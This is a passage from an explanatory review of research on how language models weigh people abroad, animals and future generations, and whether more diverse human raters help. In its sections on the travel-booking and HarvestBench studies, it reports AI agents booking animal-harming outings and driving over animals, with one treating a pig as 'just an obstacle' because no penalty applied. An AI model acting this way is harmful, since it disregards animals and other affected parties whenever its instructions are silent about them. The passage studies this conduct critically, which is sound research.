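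Other measures don't consistently favour poorer countries either. Trhlik and colleagues asked the models which countries had better "vibes", a more interesting culture and so on. Claude, Mistral's model and the Chinese model Qwen leaned towards the Global South, whereas an earlier audit cited in the study found that GPT-4o-mini favoured the Global North. *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (2025) found that three models associated "african" with more negative words than other ethnic labels, as people tend to, but that their associations with "muslim" were more positive than people's. A model could put a high value on saving a Nigerian's life and still describe Nigeria unfavourably.

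The cause of the lives result is uncertain. Mazeika and colleagues suspect pre-training, because the values of larger models from different developers converge. Trhlik and colleagues also favour pre-training as the explanation for why values change with the setting, since they saw this in models from three countries. But developers copy one another's training methods, so later training could also have made the models similar. The word-association study suggests that fine-tuning against prejudice may have overcorrected some biases, and this could have happened with lives too. Raters who knowingly put their own countries first are the least likely explanation, at least if many of them were American. Asking a base model and its finished version the same questions would help separate the effects of pre-training from those of later training.

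### People abroad who never use the model

The experiments on lives weaken the claim that models always value distant people less. They provide much less evidence about whether models overlook those people, because every question names the people affected. In the earlier a × w × h formula, asking about ten lives in Bangladesh sets a (whether the victims come to mind) to 1, so the answer can only provide evidence about the weight w and the expected suffering h. A couple asking for cheap bridesmaids' dresses doesn't mention Bangladesh, so a model that ranks Bangladeshi lives above American ones could still recommend the cheapest factory without mentioning its fire exits.

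A direct test would count how often models mention such harms unprompted. Suppose a small clothing company asks a model to choose between two dye suppliers, and the cheaper one is in a town where dye works are known to pollute the river. In one version the town is in the user's country, and in the other it is in Bangladesh. The model would need to be able to describe the pollution in both places, which researchers could check afterwards by asking who else the choice affects. If the model mentions pollution at home but not abroad, distance affects which harms it mentions. If it mentions neither until asked, it leaves out third parties wherever they live.

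The same design would work for questions about aid, migration or climate policy, but the cause of an omission would be harder to identify. A company may have told its model to stay neutral on politics, and the model might then leave out harm abroad even if its raters would have welcomed the information. Advice about suppliers is less political, so raters could have more influence on it. Even raters who care about Bangladesh could cause the omission if they prefer short answers, because that preference could discourage long warnings about foreign harms, as with the preachy paragraphs about animal welfare.

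To check, researchers could run the supplier test on the same model before and after preference training. They could also have the reward model score matched answers that do and don't mention the river, as in the earlier test on menus. If the model mentioned the river less often after training but the matched answers scored equally, the raters' preference for short answers would explain the drop better than any judgment about people in Bangladesh.

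## How do models treat the interests of animals and future people?

A developer could hire raters in Dhaka, but animals and people who haven't been born yet can't be raters. A model can learn about their interests only from other people's writing, ratings and instructions. Researchers have tested in several ways how models treat animals, but they have hardly tested how models treat future people.

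### Recognising speciesism without condemning it

Speciesism is discrimination on the basis of species. In *Speciesism in AI*, Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models 1,003 statements that the researchers considered speciesist, such as a user's praise for a soft new pigskin jacket. The models classified 86% of the statements as speciesist but judged only 34% morally wrong.

The 86% may overstate how well models recognise speciesism. The set contained no harmless statements, so a model that called everything speciesist would have scored 100%. The judgments of right and wrong are more informative, because they varied with how people use the animal. On average, the models condemned 49% of the statements about fur, 38% about hunting, 30% about leather and 28% about meat. Jotautaitė and colleagues note that this roughly follows Western norms. Newer models weren't consistently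 stricter. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet condemned 30%, 19% and 21% of the statements.

The researchers asked four models to continue phrases about killing, processing or eating an animal. The models went along with the phrase 59% of the time when the animal was a pig, cow or chicken, but refused 95% of the time when it was a cat, dog or dolphin. They also made excuses for violence in 19% of the answers about farmed animals and in under 1% of the others. Someone who eats meat may think the models were right not to condemn it, but the difference in how they treated pigs and dogs is harder to defend.

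A pig doesn't obviously suffer less than a dog, so the difference seems to reflect convention. It could also reflect the law, since a developer might train a model to refuse anything that resembles criminal cruelty to pets. The pattern wasn't universal, since one of the four models, Gemini 1.5 Pro, objected to 71% of the phrases about farmed animals. All four models are now long out of date.

AnimalHarmBench grades longer answers to practical and ethical questions. Its first version, from 2025, measured how much an answer raised the risk of harm to animals. According to Sentient Futures' *AnimalHarmBench 2.0*, that version penalised answers that might help someone break the law to rescue animals, but treated legal practices such as intensive farming as neutral. A model could therefore score well by refusing to answer or deferring to the law.

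The second version has 26 questions and 13 criteria. An AI grader checks each answer against the criteria that apply to it. One criterion is whether the answer mentions large-scale harm to animals when the question doesn't raise their welfare. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4.1 scored 0.72, Grok-4-fast scored 0.70, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.65.

These scores are hard to interpret. A critical review of the benchmark tested Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B under different instructions. As released, the model scored 0.79, although it often recommended animal products without mentioning the animals. When told to answer as an orthodox Cartesian dualist, who believes animals are machines without minds, it still scored 0.56. When told to answer as an opponent of speciesism, it scored 0.84. The benchmark ranked the three versions correctly, but their scores spanned only about a quarter of the scale,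 even though they covered nearly the whole realistic range of attitudes. If the same range holds for other models, the difference in attitude between GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 is larger than their scores suggest.

Some of the grading is also debatable. Claude Haiku 4.5 said it would save a wild boar before a farmed pig, because the boar plays a part in an ecosystem and farmers can breed more pigs. The grader marked this as prejudice, but a reader objected that the argument was reasonable. Gemini passed the same question by saying that the choice depends on the user's ethical framework.

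One of the benchmark's developers told a reader that models score close to 100% when they are given the grading criteria. They can evidently produce the reasoning the benchmark rewards, so a low score mostly shows that they don't produce it unless asked.

### Booking a bullfight

A model that writes well about animal welfare might still ignore it when acting for a user. Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* by giving ten models tools to search for outings, check availability and buy tickets. In each scenario, a user asks with some enthusiasm for an outing and doesn't mention animals. One user wants an authentic cultural spectacle in Seville. The model finds seven options: a bullfight, a tour of a farm that breeds fighting bulls, and five that harm no animals, including a flamenco show and a rooftop tour of the cathedral.

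The rest of the 13 scenarios involve marine parks, rides on elephants and camels, a horse-drawn carriage, horse and greyhound racing, captive shows, a cockfight and a bear attraction. To check that models weren't just choosing by price, rating or position in the list, the researchers made four versions of each scenario, changing one of these at a time. They ran every version three times, which gives 13 × 4 × 3 = 156 observations per model. A simple program recorded which ticket the model bought, so the scores don't depend on a grader's opinion.

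On average, 65% of the options in a scenario were harmless to animals, so a model choosing at random would score 65%. No model did better than that, and nine of the ten did significantly worse. The researchers then repeated the test, changing only the model's employer from a neutral booking company to one that favours experiences good for "the people, animals, and places" they touch. The table shows results for five of the models, with some figures calculated from the gains the researchers report.

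| Model | Harmless choices, neutral company | Harmless choices, company that values animals |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 64.7% | 94% |
| GPT-4.1 | about 37% | 54% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | about 36% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 21% | 69% |
| GPT-5.5 | 19% | 88–96% |

Across all ten models, the company's stated values raised the score by 17 to 77 percentage points, with an average of 48.

Random choice is a misleading benchmark because the researchers designed the test so that the harmful option best matched the request. An agent that ignored animals and always bought the best match would score 0%, not the 65% expected from random choice. Claude Opus 4.8's score of 64.7% therefore doesn't indicate indifference, since it ended about 101 of its 156 runs without buying the kind of outing that best fitted the request. GPT-5.5's 19% could be what a competent agent with no view about animals would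 score. Brazilek and colleagues acknowledge that the test can't distinguish disregard for animals from an effort to give users what they asked for.

The scores may also be slightly too high, because runs in which the model refused to buy anything counted as harmless, and some models completed a purchase in only 87% of runs. In their audit, the researchers found no transcript in which a model said it was being tested.

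Nobody knows what human travel agents would book in the same scenarios, though one of the researchers has designed interviews to find out. If human agents also sent most of these clients to the bullfight, the models would only be doing what people ordinarily do. A second set of requests in which the best match harms no animals would also be useful. If a model bought the best match 90% of the time in that set and 60% of the time when the best match was harmful, the 30-point gap would measure how much the harm to animals affected its choices.

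The improvement under the second company shows that most of the models could tell which outings harm animals, since the company's description didn't name those outings. Ignorance therefore explains little of the result. But the description also told the model what its employer valued, and a model may follow those values without sharing them. To measure the effect of employer values, researchers could describe a company that values something unrelated to animals, such as local musicians, and see how much the bookings change.

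The models did not consistently avoid activities that involve keeping animals captive or riding them. On average, the ten models chose a harmless option 83% of the time when the alternative was swimming with dolphins in Hawaii, but only 1% of the time when it was a marine park in Orlando. They avoided elephant rides in Thailand 45% of the time and camel rides in Morocco 2% of the time.

### Paying to spare an animal

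In the travel test, the model has to notice the harm itself. *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) instead puts an animal in the model's path and requires extra fuel to spare it. Nine models each drove two tractors in a simulated corn harvest. Whenever an animal blocked the route, the game paused and named it. The model could drive over the animal without losing fuel, swerve, which usually used 2 units of fuel, or take a longer route. Each tractor had enough fuel to finish the harvest without hitting anything. Hitting a rock used 10 units, and the models almost never did it, so they understood the choices.

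In one version of the instructions, the game scored the crew on crops, teamwork and morality, without defining morality or mentioning the treatment of animals. The other version left morality out. The table shows how often eight of the models drove over an animal that blocked the way.

| Model | Morality scored | Morality not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 84.6% |
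| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.4% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 5.4% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 88.8% | 92.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 98.8% |

The ninth model, Claude Sonnet 5, drove over 17.8% of the animals when morality counted. Its other figure isn't comparable because its reasoning was effectively switched off in that run.

Recognizing the animal was not enough to make the models consider its interests. Without the line about morality, Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned that a pig was "just an obstacle", and DeepSeek V3.1 noted that the instructions set no penalty for hitting one. Both treated the scored goals as a complete list of what mattered.

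The second column probably exaggerates what these models would do with a real tractor. Under the instructions, they were to act as though the shift were real, but driving over anything except a rock carried no penalty. That resembles a video game rule, and many people who run over pigs in video games would not do so in real life.

Small changes to the instructions had large effects. Removing four points about how the tractor works, none of which mentioned animals, cut the share of animals that Gemini 2.5 Flash drove over from 39% to about 4%, and the share for Claude Sonnet 5 from 18% to about 3%. Replacing those points with irrelevant text of the same length didn't restore the higher rate, so prompt length wasn't the cause, at least for Gemini. When morality was scored, switching off reasoning raised Claude Haiku 4.5's share from 4.5% to 94%.

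The amount of fuel needed to swerve had a smaller effect. Claude Sonnet 5 drove over 17% of animals when swerving used 1 unit of fuel and 39% when it used 8. GPT-5.6 Terra still spared about 95% at 8 units. Some models drove over animals even when swerving used no fuel.

All nine models killed wild animals more often than farmed ones, by between 0.6 and 24.5 percentage points. This is compatible with *Speciesism in AI*, where farmed animals fared worse than cats, dogs and dolphins, because the wild animals in this test were species such as opossums and mice. Brazilek and colleagues suggest that the models spared farmed animals partly because they are property, and that some of the wild animals may count as pests. The models also ran over boars more often than pigs, although the two are closely related. In both studies, an animal's treatment seems to depend on how people regard it.

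The travel test, HarvestBench and AnimalHarmBench 2.0 are not fully independent of one another. A research group called CaML led the first two and helped develop the third. CaML also works on training models to be more compassionate, and its *Our Research* argues that developers don't fine-tune models to care about non-humans. Automatic scoring leaves little room for bias in the travel and harvest results, but the group chose the scenarios and wording.

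### Inattention, pre-training or a majority view

These results could come from raters who never thought about animals, from pre-training text that treats using animals as normal, or from a considered majority view that animals count for less than people.

There is almost no direct evidence about the raters. Takeshita and Rzepka (2024), in *Speciesism in Natural Language Processing Research*, say that they had not yet analysed the preference data used in RLHF. The closest data they analysed was ETHICS, in which people labelled short descriptions of actions as morally wrong or acceptable. Of its 21,795 items on everyday morality, 864 mention an animal or a kind of meat, and one of the two researchers judged 163 of these to be speciesist. In one, a dinner of chicken liver is labelled acceptable.

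The people who wrote these labels were answering a moral question, so price and tone didn't distract them the way they might distract someone rating a wedding menu. But a question about a dinner may not make people think about how the chicken lived. The label doesn't show whether a person considered the chicken and saw nothing wrong or never considered it.

Models spared far more animals when a company profile mentioned them or the game scored morality. This shows that the models weren't taking animals into account without a reminder, but it doesn't show whether the raters had overlooked animals too. Raters who never thought about animals could produce a model that acts on animal welfare only when prompted, and so could raters who gave animals little weight but rewarded models for following instructions. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to remind raters about animals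 and see whether their ratings changed.

The main evidence for pre-training comes from the travel test. For each of the 13 scenarios, the researchers combined Google searches, news articles and the activity's Wikipedia page to measure how much of the public discussion of the activity was about animal welfare. The models chose harmless options more often when more of the discussion was about welfare (rank correlation 0.58).

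With only 13 scenarios, that figure is very uncertain, and a rough 95% interval runs from just above 0 to almost 0.9. Wikipedia alone gave a correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.36 for searches and 0.10 for news. When the researchers used the total amount of welfare coverage instead of its share, the correlation fell to 0.30 and was no longer statistically significant. They suggest that a marine park can attract a lot of criticism while even more of the discussion is about tickets. This explanation is plausible, but they offered it after seeing the results.

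Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that pre-training was the cause. Raters and developers read the news too, so a campaign against swimming with captive dolphins could influence a model through their judgments as well as through its pre-training text. Running the test before and after preference training would help separate the two, though a base model may be too unreliable with booking tools to give a useful score.

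Surveys suggest that most people think animals count for less than humans, which gives some support to the idea that this is a considered majority view. Jotautaitė and colleagues compared the models with Americans who had taken part in earlier psychological studies. In one of those studies, 296 people decided whether a human or a chimpanzee should get the only dose of a medicine. They favoured the human even when the two were described as having equal mental capacities.

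On a seven-point scale where 7 is the most speciesist, 1,122 Americans averaged about 3.6, slightly below the midpoint and far from the view that animals count for nothing. Neither the travel test nor HarvestBench required a model to weigh an animal's life against a person's. Sparing the animal meant choosing a slightly less fitting outing in the travel test and using 2 units of spare fuel in HarvestBench. The survey average doesn't support running over a pig when avoiding it takes only spare fuel.

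The models' answers also differ from the public's. They scored between 1.8 and 3.3 on the same scale, less speciesist than the public, and had no preference between a human and a chimpanzee of equal capacities. But when choosing which of two sinking boats to save, they nearly always saved one person over 100 dogs or pigs, a stronger preference for humans than adults or children showed. A model that had only absorbed the majority view should have come close to the public on all three questions. The survey questions are probably in the training data, though, so the models may have learned which answers sound enlightened.

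The travel researchers cite work showing that tourists express concern about animal welfare in surveys but then choose attractions that harm animals. The models' bookings resemble the tourists' purchases, so they depart from people's considered views only if surveys reflect those views better than purchases do.

The majority view probably explains much of why models rarely condemn meat, which most people eat. It explains the bookings and the tractors much less well, because so little was at stake for humans. Inattention explains them better, but nobody has shown that it came from the raters. Surveys could test the two explanations more directly by asking people what an assistant should book for a client who hasn't mentioned animals. The models' bookings would look like an oversight if most people chose the flamenco show once they had thought about the bull, and more like a reflection of public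 opinion if most still chose the bullfight.

### Patience is not concern for future people

The evidence on future people is thin. Most studies of how models value the future ask about money, and use delays of months or a few years. They often describe the results with a hyperbolic curve, in which a reward A that arrives after D days is worth

V = A / (1 + kD)

today. A larger k means less patience. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) gave four models a standard questionnaire and found values of k between 0.0016 and 0.0025, compared with 0.013 for people. By the formula, $100 in a year's time is worth about $63 today to the most patient models and about $17 to a typical person.

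*Utility Engineering*, which tested delays of up to five years, found that the hyperbolic curve fitted larger models' choices better. But in *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), most models didn't follow any consistent pattern of discounting when choosing between smaller, earlier sums and larger, later ones.

None of this measures concern for future people, because the person who waits for the money is also the person who receives it. *EconEvals* (2025) has a model choose between $100 now and a larger sum later on behalf of one user. Applying these discount rates to lives would be absurd, because even with k = 0.0016, a death 100 years from now would count for less than 2% of a death today.

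Experiments with shared resources come a little closer to testing concern for future people. In *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), groups of AI agents had to share a fishery, a pasture or a polluted environment without ruining it. All but the most powerful models failed to reach a sustainable balance, and even the best kept the resource going less than 54% of the time. *Navigating Social Dilemmas with LLM-based Agents via Consideration of Future Consequences* (2025) also found that agents often use up a shared resource early, and proposed a way to make them consider later consequences. But agents that overfish run out of fish themselves, so a selfish agent with enough foresight would also hold back.

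Tests of policy advice also cover too short a period. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) has models score a policy's benefits in five-year steps, ending after 30 years, so a policy could get the highest score even if it would poison a river in 2150.

Some tests do explicitly mention future generations. *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (2026) has models sort statements about values, including one that says people should feel some moral concern for future generations. *Story Imprinting* (2026) includes a rubric for grading whether an answer prioritizes people in the far future or people living now or in the near future. These tests name the people affected, as do the questions about saving lives in different countries, so they can't show whether a model would consider those people unprompted.

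The benchmark MORU, short for "moral reasoning under uncertainty", has no set of questions about people who will be born later. CaML's *MORU* presents it as a test of whether compassion extends to unfamiliar beings. According to Inspect Evals' *MORU*, 34 of its 67 questions concern organisms discovered on Jupiter's moon Europa, 16 concern digital minds, 12 concern the values of AI systems and 5 concern vulnerable humans. One of the 16 grading criteria is whether an answer considers "downstream, indirect, or future impacts", and five models scored between 0.80 and 0.94 on it. An answer can meet that criterion without considering future people, for example by discussing near-term effects on the Europan organisms.

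Many people say they care about future people, so inattention is a plausible reason for raters to neglect them. Brain Lenses' *Future Generations* describes two online surveys with 1,000 American respondents in total. One asked for people's own views on future generations, and the other asked them to guess the average American's views. The researchers behind the surveys conclude in Good Good Good's *New study* that Americans care more about future generations than others assume. Anthropocene's *Climate scientists experiment with connecting people in the present* (2024) reports an experiment in which just thinking about future generations made people more willing to make sacrifices for them, although the effect didn't appear in men. These findings are only suggestive, because people can express concern in a survey without giving anything up.

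A proper test could adapt the one with the two dye suppliers, changing when the harm happens instead of where. Suppose a town council asks a model which of two liners to buy for a landfill above its drinking water, and only the cheaper liner will eventually leak. Researchers would write versions in which that liner lasts 10, 50 or 150 years. Most victims of a leak after 10 years would be people alive today, but none would be after 150 years.

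Each version would need two forms. The first would give only the liner's lifetime, to test whether the model mentions the people who will drink the water afterwards. The second would state how many people will fall ill, to test which liner the model recommends given that information. If the model mentions the leak at 10 years but not at 150, it is overlooking future people. If it is told about the illnesses and recommends the cheaper liner only in the 150-year version, it is giving future people less weight. The second form should also state that nobody will repair the liner or find a cure in the meantime, because a model might otherwise discount the later harm as less certain.

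Researchers would also need to put the same questions to people, since a model that overlooks the leak may be no worse than the council's own engineers. To find out whether raters contribute to the problem, they could adapt the reminder experiment suggested earlier for animals. Raters would judge advice about other long-lasting projects, such as dams and mines, and some raters would first be reminded about people not yet born. The researchers would then train models on each group's ratings and check which models mention the 150-year leak.

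## Does a more diverse pool of raters close the gaps?

A more diverse pool can supply knowledge and values that a narrow pool lacks, but there is little evidence that its raters notice the parties almost everyone overlooks. Among the main attempts so far, some brought in raters from more countries or put more raters on each answer, others replaced the questions, and OpenAI asked the public about its rules.

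### More countries and more raters per answer

PRISM, the public dataset used in several of the studies above, was designed to change who does the rating. Its 1,500 raters came from 75 countries, but *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 40% were from the United States or the United Kingdom and over 65% were white. That leaves fewer than 900 people for the other 73 countries, or about 12 each on average. A sample that small can show that a view exists in a country, but not how common it is.

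DICES, a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, has many raters for each item. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) used a version in which 104 people judged each of 350 conversations. DIVE takes a similar approach to generated images. If 5% of people would notice some harm, a group of three raters has a 14% chance of including at least one of them. With 104 raters, the chance is over 99%, and on average about five would notice the harm.

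Those five are still outvoted by the other 99, so the larger panel helps only if someone looks into why a few people disagreed. Five "unsafe" marks out of 104 could also be careless clicks. Written reasons would help distinguish careless clicks from real objections.

### Raters who know the culture

When asked in Chinese whether it is bad to give a red envelope with 40 yuan in it, Meta's Llama 3.1 replied that it wasn't necessarily bad. But "four" sounds like "death" in Chinese, so 40 yuan is an unlucky gift. A rater who doesn't know this has no reason to mark the answer down.

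For *CARE*, Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025) collected 3,490 questions like this about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture. Native speakers scored nine models' answers from 1 to 10. Just nine people did the main rating: two Chinese, two Arab and five Japanese. The researchers then used DPO to train four smaller models on pairs of the best and worst answers to each question.

They also trained the same models on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset translated from English. The table shows average scores on 150 test questions per culture, with GPT-4o as the judge.

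| Model | Chinese: before | Chinese: general data | Chinese: CARE | Arabic: before | Arabic: general data | Arabic: CARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B | 6.49 | 6.38 | 6.90 | 5.33 | 5.77 | 5.85 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.29 | 7.55 | 7.61 | 4.62 | 4.85 | 5.06 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 3.78 | 4.16 | 4.89 | 3.30 | 3.88 | 3.87 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.53 | 3.31 | 3.61 | 2.11 | 2.22 | 2.39 |

Llama's Chinese score rose by 29%, the largest improvement, and the model then answered the envelope question correctly. Across the four models, the general data produced only about a sixth of CARE's total gain in Chinese but about three-quarters in Arabic, though with roughly three times as many pairs. Native judgments about culture therefore seem to have mattered a lot in Chinese and much less in Arabic.

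Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the raters, because CARE also changed the questions. Isolating it would have required people from elsewhere to rate the same answers.

Mistral hardly improved in Chinese, and on questions about Chinese cultural entities its score fell from 3.03 to 2.43. Guo and colleagues conclude that preference training works only when a model already has some basic knowledge of the culture. This makes sense, since a rater can reject a bad answer about red envelopes, but if the other answer is also bad, the choice doesn't give the model a correct explanation of the custom.

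CARE mostly addresses a lack of knowledge. It leaves out highly controversial subjects, such as whether security concerns about the niqab are exaggerated, which probably helps explain why the native raters agreed so closely (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.84–0.92). But being a native speaker didn't guarantee knowing the answers. Local people said they knew the answers without looking them up for 71% of the Chinese questions, 74% of the Arab ones and 63% of the Japanese ones.

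How the researchers found some of their questions may be more useful for finding shared blind spots than the ratings. They asked international students to search social media for posts about culture shock, using phrases such as "most surprised abroad". People who have moved between cultures notice customs that everyone at home takes for granted. For questions about social norms and everyday common sense, Google searches in English also found better answers than searches in the native language. Guo and colleagues suggest that locals rarely write such things down, while foreigners ask about them.

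### Values taken from surveys

Agarwal and colleagues tried to cover more countries without recruiting raters. They started from the Integrated Values Survey, which has answers from 156,658 people in 92 countries, and kept the 41 groups of questions about what people ought to do. Language models then turned each person's answers into imaginary requests to a chatbot, each with one reply that fit the person's values and one that didn't. The released dataset, PLURAL, covers 20 of the 92 countries, with 100 people from each and about 500,000 comparisons.

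The researchers used DPO to train separate versions of Llama 3.1 for India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. They compared the models' answers to 900 dilemmas with each country's profile in GLOBE, an older study of managers' cultural values. The average error fell by 15.7% (Japan) to 27.7% (India). Telling the original model which country the user came from reduced the error by 1.4–6.3%, which was not statistically significant.

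But the five trained models remained much more alike than the five countries. They kept only about 18% of the variation between the countries' GLOBE profiles, compared with 30% for supervised fine-tuning on the same data.

In 66% of comparisons, people in India, Brazil and Japan judged the trained models' answers more typical of their country than the original model's. This figure probably overstates the method's benefit, because the researchers chose the 36 prompts on which the two models' automatic scores differed most, and people could easily judge a stereotyped answer more typical. Against a model trained on Community Alignment, the figure was 57%, which was not significantly different from chance.

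A bigger problem for absent parties is that none of the 2,000 people in PLURAL saw a chatbot's answer. A participant might have said that thrift and family matter a great deal, but a language model determined what those values meant for a particular request. If the model overlooked the chickens' interests when the request was for a wedding menu, no participant could correct it.

Agarwal and colleagues also deliberately reproduced people's views as they found them. If a person said in the survey that bribery is justifiable, or that men should have more right to a job than women, the data supports that view. A faithful survey should do this, but it means that PLURAL also reproduces a population's indifference to anyone outside it.

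### A thousand people and OpenAI's rules

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an attempt to involve the public at an earlier stage, when a company decides how its models should behave. OpenAI surveyed about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English, though they could write their comments in their own language.

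OpenAI compared participants' views with its Model Spec, the document that sets out its rules for model behaviour. Participants didn't read the rules. Each ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts that OpenAI had selected, and explained the rankings. GPT-5 Thinking then ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time.

The 80% figure measures agreement with a model's interpretation of OpenAI's rules, though it is often summarised as agreement with the rules themselves. OpenAI acknowledges that the model had already been trained on data about human preferences, which probably influenced its interpretation. Its rankings might have matched people's fairly often even without the rules. Having the model rank the answers with and without the Model Spec would show how much of the 80% is due to the rules. If the figure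 counts pairs of answers, random rankings would have scored 50%.

The choice of prompts could have raised or lowered the figure. OpenAI picked cases where the ideal behaviour was a matter of opinion, so people might agree with the rules more often on ordinary requests. But the prompts came from principles OpenAI had already written. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) lists twelve of them, including fairness, empathy, expressing uncertainty and not producing erotica or gore. None is specifically about animals, future people or people abroad. A survey built on existing rules can find rules people dislike more easily than it can find missing ones.

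Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreement was concentrated on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The company's researchers, partly with the help of a model, turned these disagreements into proposals, which then went through internal review. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary of the study, gives the outcome of three:

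| Proposal | OpenAI's decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Make clear that persuasive political content for a broad audience is allowed, whatever the politician, party or topic | Adopted | It clarified an existing rule |
| Allow more political content tailored to particular people or groups | Not adopted | Risk of large-scale individual targeting |
| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | It fitted OpenAI's earlier intentions but needed more research and safeguards |

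Two months later, OpenAI said it would allow erotica for adults, according to *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). That month's version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) still committed the company to preventing "targeted or scaled" manipulation.

In Coyne's terms, the participants were evidence of public opinion, not an authority, because OpenAI could overrule them. It may have been right to do so on political targeting. A single tailored message can look helpful to the person who asks for it, but sending millions of them harms the voters who receive them. OpenAI notes that the study asked for preferences on individual prompts and did not necessarily raise such social effects. Similarly, participants judged erotica without being asked to consider children's safety or emotional dependence on the model.

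People from 19 countries may therefore have missed the same harm because they were all doing the same task. Or they may have considered mass persuasion and accepted the risk. OpenAI didn't take its final proposals back to the participants, so it missed a good opportunity to find out which.

### Criteria written by the crowd

CoVal, a dataset from the same survey, comes closer to recording what participants noticed. After ranking the answers to a prompt, participants rated six supplied criteria for a good answer from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). They could also write and rate their own. After cleaning, the dataset had 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria, an average of 15.4 per prompt.

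This format lets a single participant mention an overlooked party. Someone judging wedding menus could write "say how the chickens lived", even if all four menus ignored the subject. But the researchers used language models to remove criteria that were unclear or largely irrelevant to the prompt. A remark about chickens might look irrelevant to a request about a budget, so this filtering could remove the entries that mention overlooked parties.

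Nobody else saw the criteria a participant wrote, so each one has a single rating. In the full version of CoVal, a criterion's weight is its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. If 16 people give "stay within budget" an average rating of 6, its weight is 6 × 2 = 12. If the one person who wrote the criterion about chickens rates it 10, its weight is 10 × 1 = 10, nearly as much as the budget criterion.

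If the other 15 participants had seen the criterion and given it 0, its average would have fallen to 0.625 and its weight to 1.25. If they had given it 5, its weight would have been 10.6. In the first case, the others don't care about the chickens, and in the second they care but hadn't thought of them. Showing each new criterion to later participants would distinguish the two cases.

The condensed version, CoVal-core, merges similar criteria and then keeps the highest-rated ones that don't conflict, up to four per prompt. Hitzig and colleagues say CoVal-core often reflects the biases of the dominant perspectives in the pool, because it favours the strongest signals. When people want opposite things, at most one side can keep its criterion. A concern can also survive in a weaker form.

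One prompt asked about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. The full list of criteria included assessing the benefits and harms for women and pointing out "patriarchal power dynamics". The condensed list still covers women, but only with a criterion to mention how polygyny affects gender equality, which a model could satisfy in half a sentence. It also drops a request for relevant Islamic context, which conflicted with another participant's request to leave religion out.

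On average, condensing the criteria made little difference. In a follow-up study with 982 people, a little over 60% of the time, both the original and condensed criteria gave the higher score to the answer a person preferred. Both matched the crowd's combined ranking on about three-quarters of the pairs. But rare concerns have little effect on an average over 140 prompts. If few people based their rankings on the only criterion that mentions an absent party, losing it would hardly change the score.

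### Demographics are a weak guide to judgments

Developers usually diversify a pool by age, gender, race or country. This works only if those characteristics are related to what people notice or value.

The group differences that Ali and colleagues found suggest how weak the relationship can be. In a pool with equal numbers of men and women, their results imply that gender explains about 0.25% of the variation in yes-or-no judgments of toxicity. The same calculation gives only about 1.7% for the largest difference in the earlier table, which is between two age groups judging helpfulness.

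Orlikowski and colleagues studied this question using 147,648 ratings from 2,614 people, covering intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety and sentiment. They trained Llama 3 to predict each person's rating from the text alone, the text plus the person's age, gender, race and education, or the text plus a number identifying the person.

When the training data included a person's other ratings, giving the model their demographics improved its predictions somewhat, and giving it their identification number improved them much more. Most of the improvement from demographics came from people whose combination of characteristics was unique, so the description identified them individually, as the number did. For people the model hadn't seen before, adding demographics to the text didn't improve the predictions.

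That doesn't prove that groups judge alike. The safety task, which used DICES, had only 104 raters, so the model had few examples of any one combination of characteristics. The four broad characteristics also leave out a lot. Whether someone eats meat or has worked in a chicken shed probably predicts how they rate a menu better than whether they went to university.

A characteristic can also explain almost none of the difference in ratings on average but much of it on a few items. Being Kenyan makes little difference to how someone rates most answers, but a large one when an answer contains the Kenyan slur from the earlier example. Orlikowski and colleagues note that past studies found the strongest effects where the content concerned the rater's own group, such as LGBTQ people rating homophobic text. It therefore seems better to recruit raters for their knowledge of a particular subject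 than to fill demographic quotas and hope the raters have that knowledge.

### What a perfect sample would still miss

Even in a perfectly representative pool, raters notice a harm only as often as the population does. Suppose 30% of vegetarians and 4% of other people notice the harm to chickens in a menu. If vegetarians make up 5% of the pool, 5.3% of raters notice. Increasing the vegetarians' share to 20% raises this to 9.2%. In the earlier worked example, about 28% of raters had to notice for the votes to split evenly, which would require a pool that is 92% vegetarian.

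The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why changing the mix of people is a slow way to correct an oversight that most groups share. The method that helped Guo and colleagues isn't available for future people either, because it relies on people such as someone who moved from Cairo to Chicago describing what surprised them, and we can't ask future people what would surprise them about the present.

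A developer can ask existing raters to think about future people and chickens, who can't be consulted themselves. If a line on the rating form led 30% of the original pool to notice the chickens, the pool would pass the 28% threshold without new recruits.

### Directing raters' attention

In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) asked 30 crowd workers to describe their ethnicity, gender and ability, and to consider how these had affected their lives. The workers then rated the fairness of a job advertisement and a beauty advertisement. Finally, they highlighted passages in each text that seemed fair or unfair, and noted which parts of their identity had influenced those judgments.

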